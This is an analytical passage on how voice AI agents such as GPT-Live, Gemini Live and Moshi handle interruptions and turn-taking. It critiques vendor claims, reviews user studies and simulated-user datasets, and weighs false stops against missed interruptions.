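According to OpenAI's September announcement, the language-learning company Speak found in early evaluations that GPT-Live cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with previous turn-based systems. These were interruptions by the tutor. GPT-Live gave learners more time to think before it replied, which helps people who are struggling to form a sentence in a new language. OpenAI presents the result as evidence of "smooth interruption handling", but it doesn't measure what happens when the learner talks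 over the tutor.

The announcement also omits the starting rate, so the 80% cut could be a fall from 50 interruptions per hundred turns to 10, or from 5 to 1. It doesn't report how much longer learners waited for a reply after they finished speaking, and any system can interrupt less by waiting longer. In the Indian-language tests by Roy and colleagues, GPT-Live was much less likely than Gemini or Grok to wait through users' pauses, so Speak's improvement may be largely due to how often its previous system interrupted.

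Yelp, which uses GPT-Live to answer restaurants' phones, reports "meaningful improvements" in call handling but gives no numbers. Its chief technology officer adds that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences, which, if true, means that people adapt how they speak to the agent.

AWS cites human preference evaluations in which listeners favoured Nova 2 Sonic's output over that of other leading models. Listeners who only hear a voice can judge whether it is pleasant, but they can't tell whether it would stop if they interrupted.

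Google's claims are also descriptive. On its *Live dialogue* page, Google DeepMind says that its models can distinguish direct engagement from background chatter, but it gives no error rate. Google said that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, was better at telling relevant speech from traffic or television, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live gets its ‘biggest upgrade yet’ with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. In the scripted tests, Gemini 3.1 Live handled background speech better than its predecessor but still failed in a third of those trials.

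### Moshi and a cascade with real users

*Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, is an early study of people talking to such systems. Eleven people held conversations of about five minutes, on topics from a list, with the full-duplex model Moshi and with a cascade built from small open models. The researchers recorded roughly four hours with each system. Most participants were the researchers themselves or their colleagues, who knew more about voice systems than ordinary users.

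Users who interrupted Moshi got the floor 17.4% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the cascade and 61% to 64% in recordings of people talking to each other. The researchers note that the cascade often gave way when the user was merely supporting what it was saying. Its near-human score is therefore misleading, because people choose when to yield.

The study's measure of success also works against short commands. It counts a user as taking the floor only if she finished speaking after the system did, so if she said "stop" and Moshi fell silent a quarter of a second after the word, this would count as a failure. Real interruptions were also rare, and the cascade had too few for Arora and colleagues to draw strong conclusions. Both systems are now old, so the figures are of historical interest.

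The researchers also found that when Moshi paused during its own turn, the user started speaking 46.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the cascade and 15.9% in the Switchboard calls. They conclude that Moshi didn't give users enough cues that it meant to go on. If the system then resumes, the user feels that it is talking over her, although she started speaking during its turn. GPT-Live's mid-reply pauses caused the same kind of overlap with the freight carrier. A test that plays an interruption into steady speech won't produce this kind of overlap, because the system doesn't pause first.

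### Ratings of agents that allow overlap

In experiments, people rate agents that allow overlap more highly than agents that enforce strict turns. *RESPOND* (Lee, Andrist and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, an agent that gave backchannels improved older adults' engagement during sensitive health screening. In follow-up work, people found an agent that gave backchannels and allowed interruptions more natural, fluent and engaging than one that took strict turns.

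These comparisons support leaving the microphone open, but the agents compared differ in several ways at once. If an agent both says "mm-hm" to the user and stops when she interrupts, either behavior may explain its higher rating. The comparisons also set agents that handle overlap reasonably well against agents that allow none. They don't cover an agent that allows interruptions but stops at every "yeah", which might well rate below the old half-duplex kind.

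The researchers built their own agent with two settings, one for how often it gives backchannels (listening sounds) and one for how readily it tries to take the floor. They trained it on recorded conversations, with the settings based on the share of time each person spent on backchannels or on speaking. A designer can therefore choose a quiet or a pushy listener without retraining. The researchers wanted this control because an interruption that helps in brainstorming may intrude in counselling. In a pilot study, the settings affected how natural, responsive and engaging people found the agent.

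The controls apply only when the agent talks over the user. How the agent should respond when the user talks over it probably depends on the situation too. A client who says "yes" during a counsellor's careful sentence would mind the counsellor stopping more than someone brainstorming, who would quickly fill the silence.

### How often users interrupt

Designers of simulated users choose quite different interruption rates. For *SpokenUS*, a simulated customer, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) added interruptions to written service conversations and converted the text to speech. Following earlier work, they marked a quarter of the user's turns as candidates and kept those that a language model judged suitable. The collection has 79,141 interruptions in 52,390 conversations, or about one and a half per conversation. If users spoke half of the 1.2 million utterances, they interrupted in about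 13% of their turns. The caller in τ-Voice interrupted during roughly 63% of the agent's turns.

Neither number is a count of real callers. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice features, including dictation, but it doesn't say in its posts about GPT-Live how often users talk over the assistant or how often the assistant stops for no reason.

A company with live calls could estimate false stops and missed interruptions without asking users. If the agent stops and the user then says "go on" or says nothing, it was probably a false stop. If the user repeats the same words more loudly, the agent probably missed an interruption. The estimates would be too low, because some people give up and let the agent finish, and others hang up.

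### Which mistake bothers users more

In the Indian-language recordings, listeners gave about ten backchannels in a two-minute explanation. If an agent stopped for each one and stayed silent as long as the freight cascades did, the user would sit through roughly 21 to 33 seconds of silence. An agent that ignored a single "wait" with 20 seconds left to say would waste about as much time, but the user whose agent kept stopping may also have to restart the explanation ten times. False stops are therefore likely to be the bigger nuisance in long explanations to an attentive listener, because there are so many chances for them.

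In a booking call, replies are short and both errors waste less time, so the user's reason for cutting in matters more. *SpokenUS* distinguishes three reasons, and ignoring the user has a different consequence for each. If the agent starts "Successfully..." and the user says "Thank you!", she only has to hear the rest of the sentence. If she asks "Which address?" and gets no answer, she has to ask again. If the agent says "For two peo..." and she says "No, it's three", an agent that keeps talking may book the wrong table. Users would forgive the first easily and the third hardly at all, but a yield rate counts all three equally.

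Users may be more annoyed when an agent cuts them off than when it stops needlessly or fails to stop. In *Why ChatGPT Keeps Interrupting You*, a talk for the toolkit company LiveKit, Shapland calls interruptions by the agent the biggest problem in voice agents. He contrasts ChatGPT cutting in, which he finds annoying, with a dental clinic's assistant cutting in on a patient. LiveKit sells software for this problem, but Amazon's setting and Speak's figure also concern it, so customers evidently complain about it. A false stop can also lead to an interruption. If an agent breaks off at "mm-hm", takes it for a finished turn and starts a new reply, it will talk over a user who had more to say.

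These arguments rest on the consequences of errors, and user ratings could contradict them. People might resent one ignored "stop" more than ten needless pauses, because being ignored takes away their control. An experiment could test this with one model and one voice, since Gemini's setting for user speech allows either a reply that any speech can interrupt or one that no speech can. Researchers could have people try both versions while following a recipe, changing a booking or getting directions in a driving simulator, then ask which version they would keep.
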